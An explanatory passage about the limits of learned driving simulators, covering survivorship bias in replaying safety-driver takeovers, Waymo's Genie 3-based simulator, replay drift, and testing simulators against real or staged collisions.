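A simulator trained on surviving episodes also learns transitions that are too optimistic. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, this causes systematic failures in dangerous situations. Suppose 30 of 100 takeovers prevented a crash, and a developer replays all 100 episodes without the intervention in a simulator that produces only a tenth of the crashes it should. The simulator would show about three crashes, so the developer would wrongly classify about 27 takeovers as unnecessary and might train the car to keep driving in those situations.

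Waymo (2026) points out that simulators trained only on a company's own driving learn from limited experience. Broader training data could help. Waymo's new simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It can rerun a past drive along a different route, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Waymo's announcement does not report how often the simulator's crashes and near misses match real ones.

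*Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a traffic model can score well on a standard test of realism and still be a poor place to train a driving policy. In *HelloWorld* (2026), the driving policy and the simulator also drift from the recorded drive, because the policy responds to generated images and the simulator builds on its own earlier output. This drift grows as the replay goes on, so replaying only a few seconds around a takeover limits it.

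A developer can test a simulator on real collisions by hiding how each one ended and checking whether the simulator predicts it. But safety drivers prevent most of the collisions this test needs. Waymo's 2020 data contain 14 actual rear-end collisions but only one between crossing or turning vehicles, the type its simulation predicted most often. Staged tests can supply some of the missing cases, although a surprised driver's reaction is harder to stage. Waymo uses a closed course to check that its simulated car behaves like the real one, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses recordings of staged pedestrian crossings.
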